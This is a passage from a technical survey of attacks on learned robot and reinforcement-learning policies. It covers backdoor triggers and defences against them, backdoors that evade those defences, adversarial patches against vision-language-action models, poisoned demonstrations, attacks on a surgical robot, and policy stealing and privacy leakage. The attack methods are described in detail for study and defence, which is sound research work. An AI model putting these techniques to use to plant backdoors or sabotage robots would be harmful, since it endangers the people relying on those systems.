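| Sumo | 10% → 32% | 29% → 34% |
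| Ant race | 16% → 52% | 52% → 53% |

Some of the gain in Breakout comes from the extra training alone, because SHINE also raised the score of an agent without a backdoor from 19.5 to 25.0 in the same environment. Finding the trigger also matters, because plain retraining in the runner's game achieved a win rate of only 28% with the trigger and lowered the win rate without it to 38%. The StarCraft triggers were in-distribution, which suggests that SHINE can find such triggers from their effect on the agent.

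SHINE took about 17 hours on one graphics processor, and in Pong 20 failed episodes were nearly as useful as 100. However, SHINE can only be used after the trigger has done harm, which may be acceptable in a video game but not when each failure is a collision. Chen and colleagues could not reproduce SHINE's published results on Atari, even with the official code and advice from its first author.

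SHINE assumes a single trigger with a fixed shape and position. Yuan and colleagues tried to plant a moving trigger in Pong, but the attack lowered the score by at most 30%. They describe a version of SHINE that looks for the trigger separately in each observation, but had no successful moving-trigger attack to test it on. The floor patch in DGBA, which changes position in the camera image as the robot drives, would be a suitable test.

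### Searching for triggers

Plan2Cleanse searches for triggers before an attacker uses them. It queries the policy without needing its weights or training data, which Chen and colleagues call a black-box setting. For a trigger made of an opponent's movements, it builds a search tree of possible moves in a simulator and scores each sequence by how much reward the agent loses. It sometimes tries a random move and otherwise tries one close to the most harmful move found so far. It then replays the worst sequences to check that they reliably cause a failure.

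Chen and colleagues compared it with random search and with *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023), which trains a second agent to provoke failures. The table shows how often each method found at least one trigger within 1,000 episodes. In the mobile-network simulator, a hostile phone sends the trigger as a pattern of signal measurements.

| Backdoored agent | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
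|---|---|---|---|
| Ant race | 59% | 60% | 95% |
| Humanoid race | 3% | 61% | 99.7% |
| Mobile network, trigger nearly always works | 1% | 95% | 94% |
| Mobile network, trigger works fairly often | 2% | 48% | 91% |
| Mobile network, trigger rarely works | 2% | 12% | 74% |

Plan2Cleanse reported no triggers in agents without a backdoor. In the humanoid race, it used an average of 46 simulated steps per trigger, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. However, it missed the least responsive network triggers in about a quarter of trials, and no search of this kind can prove that a policy has no backdoor.

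Once the search has found a trigger, a second program checks for similar moves. When one appears, the program simulates alternatives to the agent's next action and picks the one with the highest predicted return. This raised the humanoid's win rate under attack from 35% to 53%. An agent without a backdoor won only 47%, so part of the improvement comes from planning ahead rather than removing the backdoor. In the ant race, retraining with PolicyCleanse worked better than this method, winning 40% of races compared with 31%.

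Each replacement action for the humanoid takes about 2,000 simulated steps, which may be too slow for a real robot. Each action for the mobile network takes only 50 steps, which a desktop computer calculated in 26 milliseconds, fast enough for that use. When no known trigger is in view, the policy runs unchanged.

For Atari, the method covers one square of the image at a time and records which square changes the agent's action. When the trigger appeared, it raised the Pong score from 0.03 to 0.95 and the Breakout score from 16.3 to 20.5. This version needs no clean data, but it can only locate a trigger already in the recorded frames, so it shares SHINE's main drawback.

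The results also depend on the simulator. A search over an opponent's moves will not find a trigger, such as a piece of foam, that the simulator cannot display. It may also miss harm that appears after the search's time limit (10 steps for the humanoid). A simulator poisoned with Daze would be especially misleading, because it discards the target action whenever the trigger is present, so the search would find no loss of reward. The defender therefore needs a simulator from a supplier other than the one that provided the training simulator.

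### Backdoors that survive these defences

In their later paper on supply-chain attacks, Vyas and colleagues report that InfrectroRL, which edits the weights of a finished policy, evaded both SHINE and BIRD, a method by Chen, Guo and colleagues. BIRD reconstructs the trigger by optimisation in a clean environment and then fine-tunes the policy. It can work well against ordinary triggers. In the Plan2Cleanse experiments, it raised a backdoored Pong agent's score back to 0.96, though it lowered the Breakout score without a trigger from 22.9 to 19.9.

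The design of InfrectroRL may explain why such a reconstruction fails. Its switch neuron outputs zero for almost anything except the exact pattern, so a nearly correct guess has no more effect than a wrong one and cannot guide the optimisation. This explanation is less certain for SHINE, which starts from observations that already contain the trigger. The same sensitivity could help a defender, because a filter that changes a trigger pixel even slightly should keep the switch off.

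TrojanentRL sits in the training library rather than in the policy, so Vyas and colleagues consider it immune to every defence based on retraining, as long as the defender keeps using the compromised code. A filter or planner that leaves the weights unchanged would avoid this problem.

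## Attacking policies learned from demonstrations

The recordings used for behaviour cloning mostly cover situations a competent person gets into. Someone who steers a gripper towards a cup rarely lets it drift 10 cm to one side, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from that. A cloned policy that drifts that far has little training data for its next action, and a wrong action takes it even further from the recorded situations.

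These errors can add up quickly. Suppose a clone has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step while the situation is familiar, and every action after its first mistake is also wrong. Over 100 steps, it takes about 37 wrong actions on average, compared with 1 if it always recovered immediately. An adversary who causes a mistake at the first step makes all 100 actions wrong. This is an extreme case, since real policies recover from some errors. But an agent trained by online reinforcement learning has usually made such mistakes during training and learned what to do next, while a clone has not.

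A cloned policy comes without a reward or a critic, so the adversary searches for a change that makes the policy deviate from its demonstrations rather than one that lowers its return.

### Five kinds of cloned policy

Cloned policies differ mainly in how they handle situations with several good actions. Suppose the demonstrator moved a robot arm around the left side of a vase in half the recordings and around the right side in the other half.

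- Direct regression outputs one action and learns to minimise its squared distance from the recorded one. The best single answer is the average of left and right, which hits the vase.
- A mixture policy outputs several bell curves, so one can cover the left route and another the right. The common version, LSTM-GMM, also has a recurrent network that carries information from earlier observations.
- An implicit policy gives every pair of observation and action a score called its energy, which is low for actions the demonstrator would take. To act, it samples many candidate actions and searches for the one with the lowest energy.
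- A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes noise in several steps, guided by the image, until a short series of actions remains.
- A policy with discrete action tokens has a fixed vocabulary of codes for short movements. In VQ-BeT, a transformer predicts the codes and a second output adds a small correction.

In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked all five kinds of policy in three simulated tasks for a robot arm. In Lift, the arm picks up a cube; in Can, it moves a drinks can into a small bin; and in Square, it fits a square nut over a rod. The policies receive 84 × 84 images from a front camera and a wrist camera, along with the arm's joint readings. The attack changes only the images.

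The attack computes one universal perturbation δ for each policy before the robot starts. It searches for

max over δ of the average of L(π(s + δ), a), with no pixel changed by more than ε,

where s is a recorded image, a is the demonstrator's action and L is the loss that the policy minimised in training. The adversary finds δ by taking repeated gradient-sign steps, with the gradients summed over all the recorded images. The budget was 16 of 256 brightness levels. The table shows success rates over 150 attempts, without and with the attack.

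| Policy | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct regression | 97% → 7% | 76% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| Mixture (LSTM-GMM) | 95% → 0% | 90% → 5% | 51% → 0% |
| Implicit | 76% → 69% | 2% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
| Diffusion | 100% → 47% | 97% → 0% | 96% → 1% |
| Discrete tokens (VQ-BeT) | 100% → 41% | 97% → 1% | 59% → 2% |

The paper's main result is that average success fell by at least 65% on every task, in relative terms. The smallest fall was on Lift, where the average over the five policies dropped from 94% to 33%. On the other two tasks, the relative fall was about 98%. A gripper can be slightly off and still lift a cube, but it has to place the nut precisely.

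These attacks require white-box access. Kalra and colleagues also tested perturbations calculated on a substitute policy. They call the attack grey-box if the substitute uses the same algorithm and architecture as the victim, and black-box if it uses a different algorithm.

On Lift, most of these transferred perturbations did almost nothing. The largest fall the paper reports there, 88%, was for the mixture policy, whose success rate dropped from 95% to 11%. Random noise of the same size reduced it to 41%. Transfer worked much better on the harder tasks, especially for perturbations calculated on a diffusion policy. These left the direct regression policy with a success rate of 1% on Can and 4% on Square, and VQ-BeT with 50% and 22%.

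The diffusion policy was harder to attack with perturbations from other algorithms. On the Square task, its success rate was 87–93% under perturbations from the other four algorithms, but only 12% under one from a separately trained diffusion policy. An adversary therefore gains a lot by guessing the algorithm correctly, and there are only a few popular ones to guess from.

### Does a complicated action generator protect a policy?

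The implicit policy was the most resistant to attack on Lift. It never learned the other two tasks, so its results there do not show resistance. Kalra and colleagues suggest that sampling many candidate actions gives it some redundancy against a fixed pattern. A diffusion policy also starts from random numbers, but they suggest that the same perturbed image guides every denoising step and pushes each one in a consistent direction. They tested neither explanation. On Lift, the results of attacks on the diffusion policy and VQ-BeT varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 35 percentage points, so the ranking of those two is uncertain.

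Later work on a similar action generator suggests another explanation, that the attack was poorly suited to the policy. Like the policy of Sereact's warehouse robot, π0 is a vision-language-action model and not strictly a learned agent, but the attack in question works only through a camera and the action generator. π0 uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. It starts from random numbers A₀ and computes

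Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ + v(Aₖ, o) / 10

ten times, where o is the observation and v is a learned network that gives the direction to move in. The result is a short series of actions.

An earlier benchmark found π0 much harder to fool than robot policies that output discrete tokens. Tae and Lee (2026) argue in *DRIFT* that earlier attacks ignored how π0 generates actions. It starts from random noise and turns it into actions over ten steps, using a predicted velocity, v, at each step. Their attack places a small patch over the gripper in the wrist camera's image, covering about 2% of the image, and optimises the patch to change v as much as possible at the first step. In LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the patch caused failure in 99.8% of the tasks that π0 could otherwise do. A patch of the same size optimised against the final actions caused failure in 13%, and a larger patch optimised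 against the image features caused failure in 25%.

Attacking the first three steps together was less effective, succeeding 78% of the time. Changes to the patch that do the most harm at one step can reduce the harm at another, so they partly cancel out when added together. When Tae and Lee removed the conflicting parts, attacks on the first three or five steps also succeeded every time. In the five episodes they examined closely, the patched robot closed its gripper within seven control steps, before it was near any object. Without the patch, it closed the gripper after about 46 steps.

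The implicit policy may have a similar hidden weakness. The attack on it raised the training loss, which compares the demonstrator's action with random alternatives, but the robot chooses its action by searching for the one with the lowest energy. An attack aimed at that search might reduce the policy's success rate on Lift to well below 69%.

### Poisoned demonstrations

An adversary can also tamper with the recordings before training. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in demonstrations of a simulated racing game recorded from a PPO agent. They added a 3 × 3 pixel red square to the corner of some frames in which the agent accelerated, and changed nothing else. The clone learns to associate the red square with acceleration. Because every recorded action was still correct, a reviewer who checked whether the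 demonstrator drove well would find no fault. The CS-GBA attack on offline reinforcement learning, by contrast, had to alter actions and rewards.

Marking 5% of the acceleration frames, or 2.31% of the dataset, was enough. The table shows the results for two triggers.

| Trigger in the training data | Average reward without the trigger | Share of triggered frames in which the clone accelerates |
|---|---|---|
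| None | 841 | 31% |
| Red square | 839 | 96% |
| Square of fixed random noise | 837 | 80% |

The noise square is harder to spot but also harder for the policy to learn. Normal driving got noticeably worse only when the adversary marked more than 70–80% of the acceleration frames.

Accelerating on a straight road does no harm, so the adversary should show the trigger where accelerating will take the car off the road and into situations that the demonstrations don't cover. Kalra and colleagues pick moments when the clone gives almost all the probability to a single action other than accelerating, such as a sharp left turn. They identify these moments using the entropy of the action probabilities, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is near zero in such cases. The adversary has to query the policy for these probabilities but does not need its weights.

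When the red square appeared in 100 frames per episode at random moments, it lowered the average reward only from 833 to 795. At the chosen moments, it lowered the average to −4,732. The standard error of that average is 1,179 over 100 episodes, which implies a standard deviation of almost 12,000, so a minority of episodes with very low rewards probably accounts for much of the fall. The noise square lowered the average reward from 858 to 577.

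Someone who only contributes data could carry out this attack. A person who supplied one in twenty recordings could mark every acceleration frame in them, though the experiments spread the marks over the whole dataset. The adversary also needs access to the camera's data later to insert the square, as with other triggers in the corner of an image.

### Experiments with a surgical robot

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulation, but *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 620 physical trials with a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. Surgeons control such robots by hand today, and hospitals do not yet use learned policies of this kind. A policy would do repetitive parts of an operation while a surgeon watches, possibly from another city.

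The robot worked on soft phantoms, not patients. In one task, it picked up a piece of foam and put it in a container, to imitate removing dead tissue from a wound. In the other, it pushed a needle through an artificial wound. Jin and colleagues trained three kinds of policy on 80 demonstrations of the first task and 100 of the second. They used a diffusion policy, π0, and ACT, which is a transformer that directly predicts a short series of actions.

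The adversary has white-box access and alters the video on its way through the network. Jin and colleagues compared three methods:

1. A universal perturbation, calculated in advance from the demonstrations.
2. Projected gradient descent, which calculates a new perturbation for every frame.
3. A generator network, trained in advance, which produces a new perturbation for every frame in a single pass. It may make larger changes than the other two, but its training favours changes that resemble a shift in brightness or contrast.

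Each cell in the table shows the success rate over ten trials for ACT, the diffusion policy and π0, in that order.

| Change to the video | Removing tissue | Suturing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% / 90% / 70% | 60% / 70% / 50% |
| Random noise | 90% / 80% / 60% | 50% / 70% / 50% |
| Universal perturbation | 60% / 50% / 0% | 10% / 30% / 20% |
| Gradient descent on every frame | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
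| Generator | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

The paper reports an average fall in success of 61%, which its tables show to be percentage points. Across all the attacks, including some that tried to steer the robot, average success fell from about 72% to 11%, a relative fall of about 85%. Each rate in the tables is imprecise because it comes from ten trials, but the robot succeeded in none of the 120 trials with the two stronger methods.

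Steering the instrument was much harder than disrupting the procedure. The adversary tried to shift one wrist joint in a chosen direction. The generator worked best, but it shifted the joint's movement by at most 4.6% on average during tissue removal and 0.7% during suturing, where the phantom resists the needle. Gradient descent often pushed the joint slightly the wrong way. Small shifts can accumulate over many steps, but these results are better evidence that an adversary could ruin a procedure than that it could direct the instrument to a chosen place.

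The generator is also the most practical of the three. It took 4–20 milliseconds per frame, while gradient descent took about 0.1 seconds against ACT and 3–5 seconds against the other two policies, which visibly slows the video.

This delay affected how quickly people noticed the attack. Nine students from the laboratory who had not worked on the project watched recordings of the first task and pressed a key when something seemed wrong. They took an average of 1.8 seconds for gradient descent, 5.2 seconds for the generator and 6.3 seconds for the universal perturbation. By then, the gripper had moved 12, 43 and 12 mm from its normal path. For the generator and the universal perturbation, the students tended to press the key after the gripper had missed its target or drifted away, so they were apparently reacting to the robot's behaviour rather than the altered image.

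Jin and colleagues describe the test as informal, and it included only 27 trials. The students knew they were looking for anomalies, which probably made them faster than a supervisor would be after hours of uneventful work. An experienced surgeon might recognise a wrong movement sooner than the students did. Still, a delay of a few seconds is a serious problem if the needle is already in tissue.

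### Objects and patches in the robot's workspace

An adversary without access to the video can place an object in the camera's view. Wrist cameras make this harder because they move with the arm. A flat patch on a table seen from 80° off the vertical fills only about a sixth of the image area it would fill from directly above at the same distance.

In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) therefore printed the pattern on a three-dimensional object. The policy they attacked was trained by reinforcement learning (PPO), not from demonstrations, but it also maps a wrist camera's images directly to arm movements. Its task was to reach a soup can, and the adversary's object was a mustard bottle with an altered surface.

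The attack optimises the pattern over many viewpoints, from far away to close up, so that coarse shapes form before fine detail. It also pulls the gripper towards the bottle, which keeps the bottle in view. A pattern optimised only to make the robot's actions wrong caused failure in only 15% of episodes, because the robot recovered once the bottle left the image. The full attack caused failure in 82%.

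The bottle's advantage over a flat patch grew with the viewing angle. From nearly overhead, the flat patch drew the gripper in 73% of episodes, and the bottle did so in 78%. Between 70° and 90°, the rates fell to 11% for the patch and 34% for the bottle.

Lee and colleagues then tested printed cubes and cylinders with a real Fetch robot, running 30 trials for each of four combinations of object and setting. The robot failed to reach its target in 60–77% of trials and went to the adversary's object in 50–73%. The published results don't compare these objects with a plain object in the same place, so ordinary failures of the policy may account for some of these outcomes. The attack was less effective when the lighting kept changing or when other objects hid about half of the pattern, but the robot still failed in at least half of those trials.

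In these experiments, the adversary usually attacks the same policy it used to optimise the pattern. Patches transferred poorly between policies in the DRIFT experiments. A patch optimised on π0 made its successor, π0.5, fail only 9% of the tasks it could otherwise do, and a patch optimised on π0.5 made π0 fail 25%. Tae and Lee concluded that effective attacks need the target policy's gradients.

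In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) got much better transfer with a larger patch, a 25 cm square placed under the object the robot has to handle. They optimised the patch on one policy, FastWAM, to change the internal signals from which the network computes its actions. They then used it unchanged against four other policies in simulation. All five policies take both camera images and written instructions, but the attack changes only the images. The table gives success rates on LIBERO over 400 episodes per cell.

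| Policy | No patch | Random pattern | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used for optimisation) | 96% | 62% | 33% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92% | 37% |
| Cosmos Policy | 99% | 86% | 39% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 88% | 50% |
| π0 | 93% | 76% | 26% |

Comparison with the random pattern shows that putting any unfamiliar mat under the object causes about half of the harm to FastWAM, whereas the optimised pattern accounts for most of the harm to the other four. Liu and colleagues also adapted the DRIFT attack to their own patch size and position, and it reduced π0's success to 35% without access to π0. The weak transfer that Tae and Lee found may therefore be due more to their small patch on the gripper than to a general need for the victim's gradients.

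The patch's effect depended heavily on its position. At three other places on the table, the same patch left success rates of 50–91%. In six tasks with two objects, Liu and colleagues moved the patch from under the first object to under the second. The five policies then completed only 7 of 300 episodes, but in 90% of the failures they had handled the first object correctly. An adversary could therefore choose which object the robot will fail to handle by moving the patch, without calculating a new pattern. According to the paper, printed versions of the patch also disrupted a real robot, though the main text gives no success rates for that test.

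### Defences and their cost

Jin and colleagues tried two standard defences on ACT in the tissue-removal task, again with ten trials per cell. JPEG compression removes fine detail from each image before it reaches the policy. Their version of adversarial training adds a penalty when an attack changes the policy's action, much like SA-Reg.

| Attack | No defence | JPEG compression | Adversarial training |
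|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | not reported | 30% |
| Universal perturbation | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| Gradient descent on every frame | 0% | 30% | 20% |
| Generator | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the mildest of three penalty settings, adversarial training reduced the policy's normal success by two thirds, mostly because the robot no longer grasped precisely. Stronger settings reduced it further. The defended policy also did worse than the undefended one against the universal perturbation. Neither defence helped against the generator, whose broad changes in brightness survive compression.

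Compression looked better against the DRIFT patch. At a quality setting of 50, the patch broke 2% of π0's solvable tasks, down from 99.8%. Tae and Lee then ran an adaptive attack, which optimised the patch with compression included, and the share rose to 29%. That is still far below the original figure, so compression is a useful obstacle that takes little computation, at least in simulation. Without a patch, π0 succeeded in 71–100% of episodes with compression, depending on the setting and group of tasks, and in 87–98% without it.

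A third defence retrains only the part of the network that processes images. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) developed it for OpenVLA, a policy that outputs discrete action tokens. The network calculates how much weight, or attention, each action token gives to each part of the image. Their attack is a printable patch that draws this attention away from the gripper and the target to itself. The DRIFT patch had a similar side effect in π0. In the task that Tae and Lee examined, the patch area's share of the attention from the word "bowl" rose from 1.7% to 28–33%.

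The fine-tuning method uses a frozen copy of the original network as a teacher. The teacher processes the clean image while the student, the network being fine-tuned, processes a disturbed version. Training brings the student's image features and attention closer to the teacher's. Only the weights change, so the network runs as fast as before.

In simulation, the patch made OpenVLA fail every time. After fine-tuning, the failure rate was 29% on average, but 57% in the worst of four groups of tasks. In tests on a real arm with printed patches between 5 and 20 cm wide, the average task success rate under attack rose from 23% to 65%. Zhang and colleagues report that normal performance did not suffer, which would be a much better result than adversarial training achieved in the surgical experiments. But the two results come from different policies and attacks, and a patch leaves the rest of the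 image intact for the network to use. The method also relies on identifying the attention that determines the actions. This is straightforward in OpenVLA, but diffusion and flow-matching policies would first need an equivalent.

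## Stealing policies and extracting private training information

Behaviour cloning works on recordings of a robot as well as on recordings of a person, so a competitor who can record what a robot observes and does can train a copy of its policy without knowing how the developers trained the original. An attacker may also study a trained policy to learn about the building, rewards or recordings used to train it. Most experiments with these attacks on learned agents date from 2019 to 2024, and in October 2025 Wu and colleagues still considered research on copying such policies limited.

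### Copying a policy by watching it

*Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019) examined whether an attacker could copy an agent's policy well enough to help an attack only by watching the agent. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, developed an attack for someone who can run the agent in its normal environment and record its observations and actions, but doesn't know the network, its action probabilities or the training algorithm.

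1. The attacker trains many agents of their own on the same task, using several common algorithms. A recurrent network learns to recognise each algorithm from a series of 200 actions.
2. The attacker records the victim's actions, and the network predicts which algorithm produced them.
3. A copy then trains with that algorithm by generative adversarial imitation learning. A second network learns to distinguish the copy's behaviour from the victim's, and the copy earns reward for fooling it.
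4. The attacker repeats the third step until the copy's return matches the victim's.

Unlike a behaviour clone, the copy practises in the environment, so it also learns to recover from its own mistakes.

On Cart-Pole, the pole-balancing task, the network identified the right algorithm out of five 82% of the time. This figure may be too high, because recordings of the same agents could appear in both the training and test data. For newly trained agents with different settings, accuracy still averaged 72–80%.

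Chen and colleagues tested the copying step only on Cart-Pole. In the run they describe in detail, the copy fell short of the victim's return on the first attempt and matched it on the second. When they used PPO to copy an agent trained with a different algorithm, the copy never reached the victim's return. A successful copy also behaved like the victim. In 97% of states, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their action probabilities was below 0.05, where 0 means identical behaviour. An agent trained independently with the same algorithm behaved quite differently.

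Cart-Pole has only two actions and is easy to learn, so success there is weak evidence that anyone could copy a walking robot's policy. Chen and colleagues estimate that copying takes about as much effort as training from scratch, and the attacker needs some way to measure the return. A bystander can see a robot's legs move but not its joint readings or motor commands. Someone who buys the robot might be able to record these, but might also be able to copy the weights from its storage.

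Other attackers can send observations to a policy but don't know which ones it receives in normal use. Wu and colleagues describe Stealthy Imitation, an attack by Zhuang and colleagues for this situation. It trains a copy to imitate the policy's answers and uses the differences between the two to shift its queries towards the observations the policy normally receives.

A copy also lets the attacker calculate gradients, as in a white-box attack, and try the resulting perturbations on the original. Chen and colleagues found that in Pong, these perturbations worked more often when the copy used the same algorithm as the victim. An attacker can download a public program such as KataGo instead of copying its policy.

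### Recovering a floor plan

In *How You Act Tells a Lot* (2019), Pan, Wang and colleagues noticed that a DQN agent trained on one grid map followed the same route after they removed all the obstacles. The agent had memorised the map, so its behaviour could reveal where the walls had been.

They tested this on 20 floor plans of 7 × 7 cells. The agents sensed the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions. The attacker could query the policy, knew the reward function and knew some general rules, such as that walls are one cell thick and all free space is connected. A genetic algorithm then searched for the map:

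1. It generated random maps that obeyed the rules and trained an agent on each.
2. It scored each map by how often its agent chose the same action as the victim.
3. It kept the best maps, combined parts of the better ones and changed a few cells at random, then repeated the process.

The search took just over an hour. For DQN agents, it correctly classified 90% of the 49 cells as wall or free space, compared with 61% for random search. For agents trained with a policy-gradient method, it classified 96% correctly, compared with 69% for random search. The policy-gradient agents revealed more because the attacker could compare their complete action probabilities.

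Pan and colleagues also identified the physical settings in which a policy had trained, such as road friction or the weight of a robot's torso. They trained policies under each of five to nine candidate settings and recorded how well each policy did under all of them. A classifier then picked the right setting for a new policy 81–94% of the time, compared with 11–20% for guessing.

Training on many different environments has been proposed as a defence, though the researchers who proposed it did not test it. A policy that can navigate any building does not need to memorise a particular one. Robot developers already vary their simulators for other reasons, so many walking policies probably reveal little about their training environments. A cleaning robot trained in a single house is more likely to leak such information. The defence takes more training, and the resulting policy may perform worse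 in a given building than one trained only there.

### Recovering the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Suppose an attacker knows that crossing the intersection earns 100 and that γ is 0.9, and sees that the robot always goes when the road is clear. If each step of waiting earned w, waiting once and then crossing would be worth w + 90. Since the robot doesn't wait, w must be below 10. The true value is −1, but a value of 5 would produce the same behaviour. The robot would also wait for a passing car whether the penalty for a collision was 100 points or 10,000.

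Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021), in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, used a linear program to choose among reward functions that could explain an observed policy. The program favors small rewards that make the observed policy better than the alternatives by a wide margin. The attacker knows the environment and the policy. Their example is a recommendation system whose rewards are a user's ratings, which the user may want to keep private.

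They tested whether differential privacy prevents this attack. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring inputs d and d′ and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(d) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) in S] + δ.

Here the inputs are reward functions, and two are neighbours if the Euclidean size of their difference is at most 1. With ε = 0.1 and δ near 0, replacing a reward function with a neighbour can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. Developers achieve this limit by adding noise during training.

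Prakash and colleagues trained private versions of DQN, PPO and value iteration (which computes state values directly) on 24 small grids, with ε between 0.1 and 10. The error in the reconstructed rewards did not depend on ε, and they conclude that a private policy does not protect the reward function. This is plausible because the guarantee only hides small differences between reward functions, and an agent that reliably reaches its goal still shows where the goal is.

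However, the experiment only weakly supports it. For the deep agents at ε = 0.1, the noise had a standard deviation of 94,229, while the influence it was meant to hide was at most 1. Such noise should make training almost random and the reconstruction much worse. The reconstruction error didn't grow, so it may be a poor measure of how much the policies revealed. The noise can also lower the return. A version of DQN with noise added to its value function did significantly worse than the other methods.

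### Identifying the training data

In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular recording, perhaps from someone's home, was used to train a policy. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attacked policies without access to their internals and found that they leaked more membership information when the attacker tested recordings collectively rather than individually.

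Such attacks learn from examples that were not in the training data, and the attacker usually collects these examples from the environment. Du, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ORL-AUDITOR*, tested an existing attack without access to the environment. They split a dataset in half and trained policies on each half. The attack identified the right half 45–48% of the time on test data, no better than guessing.

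Their own method is for data owners who suspect that someone has trained a policy on their recordings without permission. For each recorded episode, it works as follows:

1. A critic learns from the owner's dataset to predict the return that follows each state and action.
2. The owner trains 15 policies on the dataset, each from a different random start.
3. These policies and the suspect policy choose actions for the states in the recorded episode, and the critic estimates the value of each action.
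4. The owner averages the estimates for the 15 policies and measures how far each policy's estimates are from this average. If the suspect's distance is an outlier, the method clears it. Otherwise, it concludes that the suspect trained on the episode.

The table shows the share of episodes that the method judged correctly, with ranges across four training algorithms. HalfCheetah uses public datasets from Google and DeepMind. The last column is for suspects that combine five models to hide the influence of individual recordings.

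| Task | Suspect used the data | Suspect did not use the data | Suspect used the data and combines five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 98–99% | 96–100% | 100% |
| Bipedal Walker | 95–100% | 88–100% | 100% |
| Ant | 98–99% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| HalfCheetah | 97–98% | 100% | 52–93% |

These results don't show that the method can identify a single person's recording. The innocent suspects had trained on entirely different datasets, collected by other agents, so the method only had to distinguish one collection from another. The older attack had to distinguish two halves of the same collection, which is harder. The method might also wrongly flag a company that collected its own data with a similar controller.

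The outlier test also gives an accused company less assurance than Du and colleagues suggest when they describe its 1% significance level as 99% confidence in each judgment. The null hypothesis is that the suspect used the data, so the 1% limits how often guilty suspects are wrongly cleared, not how often innocent ones are wrongly accused. A stricter level makes false accusations more likely, and in one Bipedal Walker test it lowered the share of correctly cleared episodes by more than 10%.

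Combining five models hid the data use fairly well in only one case, the TD3PlusBC algorithm on the HalfCheetah task. A suspect can also add random noise to the policy's actions. With a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, this made detection less reliable but also reduced the policy's performance. The owner has to query the suspect policy with recorded states, which may require the suspect's cooperation if the policy only runs inside a robot. Training 15 extra policies also takes time. *TrajDeleter* (2024) proposes a faster audit that fine-tunes the original agent instead, but this audit needs access to that agent and was designed to check whether it has forgotten certain recordings.

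Differential privacy suits this problem better than it suits hidden rewards, because neighbouring datasets can differ by exactly one recording. If δ = 0 and the attacker starts with even odds, their chance of guessing correctly is at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This limit is 52% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and over 99.99% for ε = 10, so a large ε guarantees almost no protection. The guarantee is also weaker for someone who supplied several recordings. With five recordings and ε = 1, the limit rises to 99%.

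*PrivORL* (2025) applies differential privacy to the dataset instead of the policy. It trains diffusion models on the private recordings with differential privacy, then uses them to generate artificial recordings for release. Developers can train any policy on the artificial recordings without weakening the privacy guarantee, though stronger privacy generally makes these recordings less faithful to the originals.

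Other recent work mostly concerns models with a language component. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports strong attacks that use only a robot policy's actions, and finds it hard to reduce this leakage without harming task performance. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) and *Leaky Students* (2026) study language models.

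### Making a policy harder to copy

A company that offers a policy as an online service can limit the number of queries, though this causes customers some inconvenience. An attacker can get around the limit by using several accounts or collecting data slowly. Chen and colleagues suggest watching for query patterns typical of imitation, but note that their attacker sends only normal observations, which makes detection hard. Neither measure prevents an attacker from collecting data by filming a robot in a public place.

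Chen and colleagues also suggest making the agent's actions more random. Suppose the robot at the intersection picks an action at random 5% of the time. It then takes the wrong action 2.5% of the time, and in front of a car it loses an average of 0.025 × 189 = 4.7 points per decision. An attacker with a few dozen recordings of the same situation could still easily tell which action the robot prefers. Chen and colleagues did not test either defence.

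Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, train a group of policies that each do the task nearly as well as possible but together mislead an imitator. For example, the policies might take different routes around an obstacle, which defeats an imitator that averages their actions. The owner has to train several policies and accept a slightly lower return. The defence may also fail against mixture or diffusion policies, which can learn more than one route.

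### Proving that a policy is stolen

A watermark is hidden behaviour that lets an owner recognise a stolen policy. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, proposed training a policy to take a secret series of actions in response to particular observations. The watermark works like a backdoor that the owner plants.

Chen and colleagues built such a watermark for Cart-Pole from five states that never occur in normal play. During training, the agent earned 1 for taking the prescribed action in each of these states. Any other action earned −1 and ended the episode. To check a suspect policy, the owner shows it the same states. Cart-Pole has only two possible actions, so an unrelated policy with fixed but arbitrary responses would choose all five prescribed actions about once in 32 times. Convincing proof would therefore need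 more states.

Copies made by imitating the watermarked agents did as well as the originals in the normal task but did not reproduce the watermark. They were trained only on normal play, so they never learned the secret responses. The attacker doesn't need to know that a watermark exists. A watermark is therefore more useful against someone who copies the weights, although *FLARE* (2023) cites studies in which well-informed attackers removed watermarks from other neural networks by modifying the networks. Watermarking also complicates training, and a policy may not retain the watermark while it learns a complex task.

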